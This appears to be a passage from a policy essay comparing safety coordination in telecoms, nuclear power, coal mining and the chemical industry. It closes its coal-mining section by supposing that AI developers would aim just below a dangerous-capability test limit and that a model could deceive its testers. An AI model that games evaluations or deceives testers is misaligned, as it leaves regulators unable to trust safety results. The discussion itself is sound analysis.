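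In *China's WAPI Policy*, Cromer explains why foreign companies distrusted the standard. Anyone could download the Wi-Fi specification for free, but a foreign manufacturer could get WAPI only by negotiating with one of two dozen Chinese companies picked by the government, some of them potential competitors. These companies might charge a high price or ask for the manufacturer's technology in return. Cromer found it unclear whether WAPI was more secure than Wi-Fi, and outsiders could not easily check because China kept the cipher secret until 2006.

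In March 2004 Intel announced it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. The US secretaries of state and commerce and the trade representative wrote to Beijing to object, and in April China suspended its WAPI order indefinitely. The international Wi-Fi engineers finished their own repair to the encryption that summer. Beijing kept promoting WAPI less openly, telling government buyers to prefer WAPI equipment from 2006 and, from 2009, approving phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. The original order led to a trade dispute and did not improve anyone's security. Procurement and product approval eventually got WAPI into many phones, though their owners rarely use it.

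InternetNews' *China Backs Down on WAPI Deadline* reported that in the April talks China also promised to be neutral between technologies for third-generation phones. The promise mattered because Datang, a state-owned equipment maker, had developed a third-generation standard called TD-SCDMA with help from Siemens. Beijing put off issuing licences for years while the technology matured. In January 2009 it gave each of its three state-owned carriers a different standard. China Unicom got WCDMA, China Telecom got the American-designed CDMA2000, and China Mobile, by far the largest with about 450 million customers, got TD-SCDMA. The government had kept its promise in a literal sense, since it allowed all three technologies.

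A private company with a dominant position would probably have fought to avoid the least proven technology. China Mobile could not easily do so, because the Communist Party chooses the heads of all three carriers. In 2004 the party had moved senior executives from one carrier to another, so each could expect to depend on it for the next job.

China Mobile built the network as ordered, at an estimated cost of around 200 billion yuan, according to the Chinese press. Few phone makers supported TD-SCDMA, and China Mobile could not sell the iPhone until January 2014, by which time its rivals had won many of the customers who spent most. But it had about 190 million 3G customers by the end of 2013, and Chinese manufacturers had gained patents and experience that helped them with 4G, when a related Chinese-backed technology became an international standard. The order may well have been worth the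 money as a way to strengthen the equipment industry, but it was a poor way to give China Mobile's customers good phone service. Companies that receive a safety order from a government with industrial ambitions have reason to ask whether it mainly serves safety or industry.

### How GSM's encryption failed everywhere

State interests had already affected security in GSM. The standard encrypts calls between the phone and the nearest mast with a secret key. The longer the key, the more possibilities an eavesdropper has to try. Engineers who worked on the standard have since said that British officials pressed for a short key, while the West Germans, with Warsaw Pact listening posts just over the border, wanted a longer one. The final design used a 64-bit key, but in practice ten of those bits were always zero, which made the key 1,024 times easier to guess. Western European networks used a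 cipher called A5/1, and the designers made a deliberately weaker one, A5/2, for export.

The designers kept both ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2, secret, so independent cryptographers could not test them beforehand. Researchers reverse-engineered both in 1999 and broke A5/2 almost at once. By 2000 others had shown that an ordinary personal computer could break A5/1 after a lot of preparation. In 2003 three Israeli researchers found that A5/2 endangered even networks that never used it. Phones used the same key with both ciphers, and GSM did not require masts to prove they were genuine. An attacker could therefore record a call encrypted with A5/1, set up a fake mast, order the phone to use A5/2, recover the key in moments, and decrypt the recording.

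By then the standard had spread far beyond Europe. Billions of phones in more than 200 countries eventually had the same weakness, including phones in countries whose governments took no part in the decision. The more widely a mandated standard is adopted, the more people its flaws affect.

The American policy did not produce strong encryption either. In 1997 cryptographers broke the cipher that protected dialled numbers on American digital phones. An industry committee had designed that cipher in private too. Competition between systems gave companies no strong reason to offer better encryption, because customers could not tell how good it was. Secret design and the wishes of intelligence agencies probably explain the weakness of GSM's encryption better than standardisation does, though standardisation explains why the weakness spread so widely.

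### Salt Typhoon

Separate American carriers were vulnerable in another way, because no regulator had given them a common security standard and each defended its network as it saw fit. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) recounts how a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon got into at least nine carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of politicians, including Donald Trump. The hackers exploited publicly known flaws that the carriers could have fixed. At one carrier, according to The Record, they compromised an administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers.

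Having many companies did not provide much protection, partly because they relied on much of the same technology. They bought equipment from the same few manufacturers. A 1994 law known as CALEA required them all to build in a way for police to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and the hackers copied some of the information connected with those orders. The companies also exchanged calls through SS7, an old signalling system that lets networks find each other's customers. A report commissioned by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had warned in June 2022 about weaknesses in SS7 and elsewhere, and Gallagher found that the agency kept it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks. But Congress might not have acted, and two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for early reconnaissance,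 not to get in.

Fortune (2024) reported that Anne Neuberger, then the White House's senior official for cybersecurity, had concluded that voluntary security practices were inadequate. Britain had made telecoms security binding by law in 2021 without owning the carriers. Neuberger asked British officials whether their rules would have prevented the attack, and California Insider quotes their answer: "we would have found it faster, we would have contained it faster." This claim is untested and comes second-hand from officials praising their own rules, but it is modest and quite believable.

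The FCC briefly tried something similar. In January 2025, five days before the change of administration, it ruled that the wiretap law already obliged carriers to secure their networks against intruders. Carriers would have struggled to comply without basic steps such as changing default passwords and fixing known flaws. Three trade groups asked the FCC to reconsider the next month, and in November, under its new leadership, it voted 2–1 to withdraw the ruling. Its order, *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), called the earlier reading of the law unlawful and the ruling ineffective, and relied on carriers' promises to fix flaws faster and share more information. In USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), the trade groups welcomed the change and said that companies needed "agility".

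The FCC may have been right about the law, since Congress wrote it to help the police listen in, and applying it to passwords was a stretch. But Congress has not passed a better one. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz under which a group of officials and companies would write best practices within 18 months and review them every two years. Carriers could choose whether to follow them and whether to let outside assessors certify the result. Cruz avoided mandates on the grounds that they quickly go out of date, and GSM's long hold on its spectrum supports that argument.

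Even a firm order needs follow-up. A House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the US after the government had tried to exclude them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*).

### France's standardised reactors

A state monopoly can standardise more thoroughly than a telephone regulator. After the 1973 oil shock, the French government committed the country to nuclear power. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned power company, ordered reactors in series from one manufacturer: 34 of about 900 megawatts, 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. EDF connected all 58 to the grid between 1977 and 1999. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth in the mid-1970s to about three-quarters by 1990, a faster change in power supply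 than almost any other large country has made.

Construction costs rose despite standardisation. France's national audit office put them at about €1.1 million per megawatt for the earliest of these plants and €2.1 million for the most expensive, in 2010 money. Much of the increase came when EDF changed to a larger or newer design, while repeating a design within a series seems to have kept costs down. In the United States, where dozens of utilities ordered reactors of many designs and the rules changed during construction, costs rose several times over.

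EDF could also apply what it learned at one reactor to all the others like it. In 1991 it found a crack in the lid of a reactor vessel at Bugey, near Lyon. It inspected the other reactors for the same defect, then replaced lids across the fleet, without having to persuade any other company that the problem was real.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in late 2021. During a ten-yearly overhaul of the Civaux 1 reactor in western France, inspectors found cracks in pipes in the system that floods the core with cooling water in an emergency. The cause was stress corrosion, in which steel under tension slowly cracks in hot water. Civaux 1 was one of the four largest reactors, and EDF soon shut down the other three. It then found the same problem at Penly 1, one of the 1,300-megawatt reactors, and had to check the rest of the fleet.

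Spare equipment protects against random breakdowns but not against a common-cause failure, because the spare has the same flaw. At the end of August 2022, 32 of EDF's 56 remaining reactors were out of service. Annual output fell 23 percent, from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time since 1980. Corrosion was one cause, and another was routine maintenance that the pandemic had delayed, much of it to 2022.

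France would have been worse off if it had standardised completely. The cracking depended heavily on the layout of the pipes, which differed between series, and the older 900-megawatt reactors proved much less vulnerable. Standardisation also made the repair easier, since EDF could design replacement pipework for a whole series, and output was back to its 2021 level by 2024. Nobody was hurt. EDF disclosed the cracks, and the regulator, which is independent of EDF, had the authority to keep reactors closed. If EDF had been less candid, the shared flaw could have been far more dangerous.

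If a government required every AI developer to use the same safety evaluation, a dangerous tendency that the test missed in one model might go undetected in all of them, with no rival's different test to catch it. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring a minimum amount of testing and leaving companies some choice of method, but the results would be harder to compare.

### Why phones are the easy case

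Unlike most safety standards, GSM gave operators, including those outside Europe, a selfish reason to join once enough of the market had committed. An operator that adopted it could buy equipment from a larger and cheaper market and let its customers use their phones abroad, while one that refused mainly hurt itself. Funk and Methe (2001), in *Market- and committee-based mechanisms*, found that when one large region chose a single standard, other countries tended to adopt it too. Such an agreement needs little policing, unlike the agreement on precautions in the race model.

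GSM contained both kinds of rule, and they spread at very different speeds. Customers could use their phones in several countries within a few years of the launch. Engineers added a stronger cipher, A5/3, to the specification in 2002, but it cost money to install and brought in no new customers. Deutsche Telekom, a large operator in a rich country where people care strongly about privacy, was still introducing it in 2013. Governments could have set a deadline, as they had for the radio spectrum, but some were content for calls to be easy to intercept.

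AI developers have behaved similarly. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Within about five months, OpenAI and Google had announced that they would support it, without any government having to ask. But in 2025 their safety frameworks still differed on how much extra computing power should trigger new tests.

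## What happens when officials are given safety targets

Like GSM's stronger cipher, ventilation and gas drainage in a coal mine cost money and win no customers, because coal from a dangerous mine sells for the same price as coal from a safe one. China's central government responded by ordering mines to close and, from 2004, by tying officials' promotions to the number of accidental deaths. Economists have measured the results in detail, partly because deaths are easier to count than most safety failures.

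In 2007 China produced about 41 percent of the world's coal and the United States about 19 percent. At least 3,598 people died in Chinese coal mines that year, compared with 34 in American mines, so China's death rate per tonne was almost 50 times as high.

### Who ran the mines and who inspected them

In 2003, China's 94 large "key" state mines produced nearly half its coal. Smaller state mines under local governments produced about a sixth, and township and village mines produced the rest.

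The government began licensing township and village mines in the 1980s because it wanted more coal quickly. Xu and Nakajima (2013), in *The Role of Coal Mine Regulation in Regional Development*, count 81,000 small mines at the end of 1996, when the United States produced a similar amount of coal from about 2,200 mines in all. Most of the small mines had fewer than ten workers, often local farmers without training. They typically extracted 10 to 15 percent of the coal in a seam and wasted the rest. A key state mine extracted about half. But the small mines paid low wages and avoided the insurance and schooling costs that state mines bore, so they could make money while the state mines struggled.

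Beijing decided to close the small mines or merge them into large state-owned companies, and it shut more than 10,000 in 1997 alone. Local officials resisted, because private mines supplied them with tax revenue and bribes. Martin (2016) judges the campaign of the late 1990s a failure in *Media coverage, industrial policy, and safety*. Several of the main coal provinces forcibly nationalised most of their private mines, but only after 2007. Martin found that this happened only in the provinces whose accidents received the most press attention, which made the accidents look like a threat to social stability.

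By 2009 the four largest companies produced 20 percent of China's coal, up from about 7 percent in 1996. State ownership and concentration rose together, so it is hard to attribute the change in safety to either one alone.

Until March 1998, a central ministry both ran and inspected the key state mines. Beijing then gave the provinces the mines' management, taxes and safety supervision, hoping to make the mines profitable. In February 2001 it took back only safety supervision and gave it to a new national agency, so from then on the mines' inspectors and managers answered to different levels of government.

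### Why more miners died under provincial supervision

*Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) uses these changes in supervision to study collusion between regulators and mines. Their 2011 working paper, *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, covers the key state mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005. It compares the three years of provincial supervision, 1998 to 2000, with the years before and after. Under provincial supervision the mines had between 1.0 and 1.3 more deaths per million tonnes of coal, an increase of about half the average rate of 2.45. The state owned all of these mines throughout, so private ownership cannot explain the rise.

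Jia and Nie explain it with a model of a bargain between a mine and its local government. The mine can use a safe method or a cheaper, dangerous one, which causes an accident with probability p. To use the dangerous method, it has to bribe a local official, who also receives a share s of the tax on the mine's output. If there is an accident, higher authorities detect it with probability m, in which case the mine pays a fine f and the official loses a career worth R. The expected penalty is mpf for the mine and mpR for the official, and the bargain goes ahead if each gains more than their expected penalty. Giving the provinces the mines' taxes raised s and made the bargain more attractive, while a more active press raises m and makes it less attractive.

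The bargain could be very profitable for the mine. *Death by Market Power* (Zheng 2024) estimates that saving one miner's life cost a mine about 7 million yuan in lost production, while the standard compensation for a death was about 3 percent of that.

Since nobody records bribes, Jia and Nie compared provinces by whether the vice-governor responsible for safety was born there. They assumed that a native would have more local connections and could strike an illegal deal more easily. A little under half of the 71 vice-governors in the study were natives. During the years of provincial supervision, provinces with native vice-governors had about four more deaths per million tonnes than the others. Birthplace made no difference before 1998, and mostly none after 2001.

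The comparison between periods is fairly weak evidence on its own. Every province made the change at the same time, so anything else that happened in China between 1998 and 2000, such as a slump in the coal market, could have contributed. The rise after the handover is clearer than the fall after Beijing took supervision back, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The birthplace comparison is much stronger evidence, because native and non-native vice-governors would have faced the same slump. It still doesn't prove bribery, since natives might have been more reluctant to close mines that employed their neighbours.

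Such bargains did happen. When a mine flood in Nandan county, in southern China, killed 81 people in July 2001, local officials helped the owner hide it. Investigators later found that the head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes. Companies can also be connected to officials in subtler ways than bribery. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studies worker deaths at companies with political connections.

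The study suggests that safety coordination depends partly on which part of the state directs the industry. Provincial governments had as much formal authority over the mines as the ministry before them, but they also kept the mines' taxes.

### How far deaths fell

China's official count of coal-mine deaths fell from almost 7,000 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, while output more than doubled. Between 2002 and 2009, deaths per million tonnes fell by about 70 percent in large state mines, 80 percent in local state mines and 85 percent in township mines. Closing the worst mines must have lowered the national death rate, but it cannot explain the improvement in the large state mines, which stayed open.

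Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, accepts that the official figures are not always reliable, but concludes it is "almost impossible" that safety did not improve remarkably. If the 2002 death rate had continued, more than 17,000 miners would have died in 2018. Officials can hide some deaths, but hiding that many every year would require silencing thousands of families, as well as hospitals and surviving miners.

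Wright is more careful about the cause. China became richer, workers could find other jobs, and the coal industry became profitable enough to pay for equipment, all of which would have made mining safer under any government. He thinks the state's commitment was central "at least to the speed and magnitude of the improvement", which leaves open how much of the improvement was due to safety policy.

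Zheng has a rival explanation for the improvement in the death rate. Power plants, the main buyers of coal, were able to pay on average 12 percent less than the coal was worth to them. The low prices led mines to buy less machinery and rely more on blasting, which is more dangerous. The plants lost some of this bargaining power when the government restructured the electricity industry in the early 2000s, and Zheng roughly estimates that this change accounts for 53 percent of the improvement.

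If this is right, much of the gain came from a government decision that had nothing to do with safety. It also means that concentration among a company's customers can harm safety even when the company has many competitors. The estimate depends on a complicated model of how mines choose their methods, so the exact percentage deserves little confidence, but the mechanism is plausible. The mechanism is also compatible with Wright's view, because a mine can more easily obey an order to install machinery when it can afford the machinery.

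### The death ceilings

In January 2004 China's cabinet, the State Council, ordered every province to meet annual safety targets. The national work-safety agency then gave each province a "death ceiling" for total accidental deaths and separate ceilings for categories such as coal mining, fires, railways and roads. The nationwide target for the first year was a 2.5 percent reduction. Exceeding a ceiling hurt provincial leaders' chances of promotion. The agency also published each province's deaths beside its ceiling in the *People's Daily*, the main Communist Party newspaper, so rival leaders could see which provinces were over their limits.

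Reported deaths fell by about 45 percent between 2005 and 2012. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, suspected that some of this decline was fabricated. They divided each province's reported deaths for the year by its ceiling, so a province exactly at its ceiling scored 1. Because accidents depend partly on luck, roughly as many provinces should have finished slightly above 1 as slightly below it if officials were counting honestly.

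Many provinces finished the year just under their ceiling and very few just over it. The break at the ceiling appeared in every category of accident and was far too sharp to be chance. When Fisman and Wang looked at the totals for the first nine months, before any official had passed or failed, the break disappeared in every category except coal, where a smaller one had already formed at three-quarters of the annual ceiling. Most of the adjusting therefore happened in the last three months of the year.

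In an interview with the American Economic Association, *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017), Fisman gave the example of a province that is allowed 1,300 deaths and makes sure to report 1,300 and not 1,301. He claimed only that officials had found some way to fudge the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. Road deaths were easy to fudge because a death counted towards the ceiling if the victim died within seven days, but counted as natural if the victim lived for eight. A hospital could therefore help the province by keeping a dying patient alive for another day or two. Work accidents also left room for argument, for example over whether a death at an unlicensed company counted as a workplace death.

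Officials had a reason to report deaths just below the ceiling rather than far below it. Each year's ceiling closely followed the deaths reported the year before, so a province that did very well got a harder target the next year. Fisman and Wang looked for provinces that had exaggerated their deaths to get an easier target, and found none.

Some of the improvement may be real despite the break at the ceiling. A governor close to the limit in November could order the most dangerous mines to stop work until January, which would save lives and also produce a break. Fisman and Wang say they cannot rule out real gains.

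Fisman and Wang also looked at provinces that passed the pressure down to city officials through rules known as "no safety, no promotion". Guangdong adopted them in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had done so by the middle of 2015. They associate the rules with larger declines in deaths. In provinces that introduced them during the period, the chance of exceeding a ceiling fell by about ten percentage points, from a baseline of 19 percent, though this estimate only just meets the loosest common standard of statistical significance. The rules also seem to have had little effect in provinces comfortably under their ceilings, where extra care should have saved lives too. Part of the effect may therefore be better cooperation over the paperwork, since city and provincial officials now both wanted reported deaths to stay under the ceiling.

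Judging officials against one another may also spread good or bad habits among them. Shi and Xi (2016) found in *Neighborhood Effects in Bureaucracy* that a Chinese city's deaths in mine disasters rise and fall with those of its political neighbours, the cities whose officials compete with its own. State direction had removed some of the competition between companies, but officials still competed with each other, and an official who sees rivals tolerate dangerous mines has less reason to close any.

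### How newspapers covered accidents

Newspapers could in principle have exposed false figures. Jia and Nie found fewer deaths in provinces that published more newspapers per person, but this result weakened when they allowed for other differences between provinces, and they call it very preliminary. The state owns all Chinese newspapers. The party directly manages some, which government offices and other organisations subscribe to. Evening and metropolitan papers are more independent and depend on household readers who pay for them.

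*News Content in Government-Controlled Media* (Chen, Egorov and colleagues, 2019), a preliminary draft, compares how the two groups reported coal-mine accidents that killed 30 or more people. It covers 31,249 articles about 80 accidents between 2000 and 2018. It separates mines owned by the central government from all others, which it calls private although some belong to local governments.

The main results cover the years from 2007, when new rules required the State Council to investigate every accident of this size. The table converts the estimates into ratios, which show how many articles newspapers in the same province published in the first week relative to newspapers elsewhere.

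| | Party newspapers | More independent newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Accident at a centrally owned mine | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Accident at any other mine | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Party newspapers gave local accidents at centrally owned mines about as much space as the independent papers did, but they wrote far more about accidents at other mines. Chen and colleagues interpret this as distraction. A local newspaper cannot ignore an explosion that everybody in the district knows about, but it can fill its pages with the failings of other owners. The two groups differed most in stories about victims' families, which are upsetting but not forbidden. Both were equally cautious about mentioning the central government or party leaders. Before 2007, when mine accidents were less politically embarrassing, the two groups covered them in much the same way.

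There is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. The comparison after 2007 rests on 25 accidents, only four of them at centrally owned mines, so one unusual case could strongly affect the result. If the pattern is real, anyone who judged mines by Party newspapers would have thought state mines safer than they were. The coverage may also have helped the case for nationalising private mines, since Martin found that press attention was what made provinces act.

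### Punishment after an accident

On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi, China's best-known coal province, killed 82 people, left two missing and injured 128 (Global Times, *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation*, 2026). It was the country's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the county's Communist Party chief had inspected the mine a few months earlier.

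The authorities put that party chief under investigation, along with three county emergency officials. *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast* (Liang, 2026) reports that a deputy head of the provincial emergency department was also under investigation. In July, investigators began investigating the top mine-safety official of a major coal region, according to ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026). If the corruption allegation is true, the bargain that Jia and Nie described persisted despite national supervision and two decades of targets.

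Punishing so many people gives officials a strong reason both to prevent accidents and to hide the ones that happen. China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026) describes local officials who altered the time of an accident. Chinese rules require someone to notify the county government within an hour, so the time can determine whether an official has broken the law. In the same month, courts sentenced 41 people over fatal accidents at iron mines in Shanxi, for offences that included bribery and failing to report accidents (China Daily, *41 sentenced over fatal mine accidents*, 2026).

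### How an outsider can tell real gains from altered figures

The coal record contains both accurate and altered figures, and it is hard to tell them apart. The break in reported deaths at the ceiling is a good warning sign of manipulation, but only because the target was a sharp limit. If officials had instead received slightly more credit for each death they avoided, they would still have had reason to alter the numbers, but the alterations would have been spread out and much harder to see.

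Fisman and Wang found the smallest breaks for fires and for accidents with three or more deaths, which are harder to hide because they attract attention and leave less room for reclassification. A reported fall in these accidents is therefore more trustworthy than a reported fall in single deaths.

*Where Are the Missing Dead?* (Liu 2023) compared reported accidents before and after the ceilings on deaths and estimated that the ceilings cut reported deaths by 33.8 percent. The whole decline came from sectors where officials could not check one another's reports. Reported road deaths, which officials could check, did not clearly fall. This suggests, but does not establish, that peer checks kept the road figures accurate and that much of the decline elsewhere was false. The road estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall, and inspectors can close a mine more easily than they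 can improve the nation's driving.

The most convincing evidence that Chinese coal mines became safer is physical. Mines that have become safer usually have more machinery and fewer people underground, and outsiders can check both without relying on reported deaths. Zheng reports that machines did less than 40 percent of Chinese coal mining in 2000 and 65 percent by 2010. Tens of thousands of small mines also closed. Together, these changes make a large real improvement very likely, even if officials manipulated the year-end death totals.

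All these checks depend on what the state lets people see. The work-safety agency stopped publishing death counts and the ceilings set for them at the end of 2011, though the targets remained in force. It didn't collect the figures for the third quarter of 2012 because of that year's party congress.

Safety results would be harder to check for AI than for coal. Suppose a government required extra safeguards for any model that scored above some limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Developers would have a reason to land just below it, as provinces did. Fisman and Wang could see the break in total deaths because they had 248 annual results to compare, whereas a few developers releasing a few models a year would produce too little data to show a pattern. There may also be no equivalent of the large accident that nobody can hide, because a model can deceive its testers without killing anyone.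 Regulators would need evaluators who run their own tests on the model and whose promotions don't depend on the results.

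## How private companies police each other

Under China's death ceilings, officials reported their own figures to superiors who would punish them for bad ones. American nuclear power companies instead set up a system in 1979 in which engineers from one company inspect another company's reactors. The grades go to the chief executives of all the companies but not to the public. No law required companies to join, but every company running a reactor did.

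Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the fullest account of how American nuclear power companies came to police each other. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down because of equipment faults, design problems and human error. Nobody was hurt, but power companies later cancelled nearly 100 planned or partly built reactors, though high costs and slow growth in demand also contributed. Before the accident, each company had run its plants largely on its own. Afterwards Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee".

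By the end of 1979, US nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organization funded by its members and governed by their executives. Its first president was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine. By 2010 it had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million, and it paid salaries that matched the industry's, which government regulators can rarely do.

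### A plant inspection

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), from the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling. INPO then covered 104 reactors at 66 sites, run by 26 companies, and inspected each site every two years.

An inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO staff and a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for a single inspection and could not work for the company being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant and two weeks on site. It looked at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, watched operators deal with simulated emergencies, and examined how the plant corrected its mistakes. INPO discouraged checklists because it didn't want plants merely ticking boxes. Writing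 the report took another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more. The plant then had to explain how it would address each problem. INPO posted lessons that were useful elsewhere on a private website, without naming the plant.

Each site also received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant that the plant would shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a conference each year, INPO's president showed the 26 chief executives every site's grade in a private room. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO named only the plants with a 1. One chief executive told Rees that this was "management by embarrassment" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*).

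Poor grades also cost money. The companies insured their plants through a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Its staff could read the grades at INPO's office, and it charged lower premiums for plants with better grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and none ever tried.

The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), did its own inspections and could close a plant. INPO met with the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends. It did not share its grades, but it told the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

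INPO at first sent every inspection report to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them tactful to the point of evasion, because the executives who controlled INPO were nervous about blunt language in such widely circulated documents. After about five years INPO began sending each report only to the company concerned, made the language tougher and added the numerical grades. In testimony reprinted in Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the oil-spill commission that confidentiality had made discussions more candid. But people living near a plant cannot find out how INPO graded it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also asked whether an industry-funded body can judge the industry impartially.

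### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems, including staff sleeping on the job. Further inspections, a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive changed little. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs. INPO had no legal power to close the plant or remove anyone, so it depended on the NRC to order the shutdown and on a board of directors that cared about the industry's opinion to remove the executives.

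The worst known failure came at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. On 5 March 2002 workers doing repairs found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to help control the reactor, had leaked through cracks and eaten away the metal. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was about four inches by five and six inches deep, through all the carbon steel to the stainless steel liner. The liner, less than half an inch thick, was the only thing holding back the reactor's high-pressure water there.

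Signs of corrosion had been present since at least 1998. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* lists filters clogged with boric acid and corrosion particles, and deposits on the air coolers and the lid. In 2000 the plant showed the NRC's resident inspector a picture of the rust. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for not following up on what had happened at other reactors (*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*).

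The cracks at Davis-Besse were the same kind as the one at Bugey that led EDF to replace reactor lids across its fleet. American owners made their own decisions, and most still had their original lids in 2002. INPO can hardly avoid some of the blame, since passing on such lessons was one of its main jobs and its teams had been visiting the plant for two decades. In this case, a state-owned monopoly learned the lesson faster than private companies with a very good system for sharing lessons.

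Government inspectors did no better. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down and check for cracks by the end of the year, but it compromised and let the reactor run until mid-February. The plant then stayed shut for two years. By 2010, Ellis said, INPO had greatly expanded its work on safety culture, the habits that determine whether people act on a warning.

### Why the companies accepted it

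American reactors improved a great deal in INPO's first three decades. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 percent of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year, and it had seven automatic shutdowns a year. By 2010 it produced 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns, and its workers received about a sixth as much radiation. INPO was not the only cause, because operators were gaining experience and the NRC had tightened its own oversight after the accident. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors that went through a longer licensing review had fewer reportable safety events in operation. This is a correlation, but it held after allowing for many other differences between reactors, which suggests that the regulator mattered too.

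Still, the companies took the unusual step of letting rivals' engineers into their plants and paying for it, largely because they faced a shared threat. Countries can make electricity in other ways, so a bad accident at one plant could lead the government to close them all. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking. An economy cannot do without banks, so bankers had less to fear from another bank's recklessness and less reason to police it.

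The companies were also few enough for their heads to meet in one room. Most were regional monopolies, so they lost no customers when they lent their best engineers to a struggling plant in another state. State commissions set their prices to cover approved costs, so customers usually paid for safety work. This corresponds to an enmity close to zero in the race model, which then predicts full precautions. In reality, companies could still save effort by relying on everyone else's care, so they needed inspections.

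American governments helped the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though they neither founded it nor told companies how to run reactors. Governments had protected the companies from competition, and they could close a plant that ignored its peers.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar without the inspections. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced most of the country's chemicals, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made every member join.

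*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, accidents and emergency planning. The codes told companies which activities to carry out but let them choose their own targets, so a company could in theory satisfy the pollution code by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel members but never had, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association avoided penalties partly because antitrust law often limits those that competitors can impose on each other.

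King and Lenox compared pollution from members and non-members. In one analysis, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, neither group clearly did better. They concluded that such programmes are hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Joining can even help a careless company, because the public can no longer easily tell it from a careful one.

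Companies that expected trouble reducing pollution may have been more eager to join Responsible Care, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at each company's other plants. If Dow faced local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, for example, it would have more reason to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners had such reasons to join became cleaner than similar plants, the programme probably caused the difference.

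Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable plants. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6 percent a year, so joining set members back by more than a year.

Responsible Care seems to have worked better at preventing accidents. In a separate study, the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents at chemical plants by more than half. The difference makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the harm from pollution falls mostly on other people. A voluntary programme can help companies do something already in their interest, but Responsible Care did not get them to bear a cost for the public's benefit. The association later required outside audits,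 as Basta notes. Both pollution studies cover only the period before that, so they can't show whether the audits helped.

INPO also had few formal penalties. It differed from Responsible Care mainly in that it sent people from other companies to inspect plants, and an insurer and a regulator acted on what the inspectors found.

### What happened when reactors had to compete

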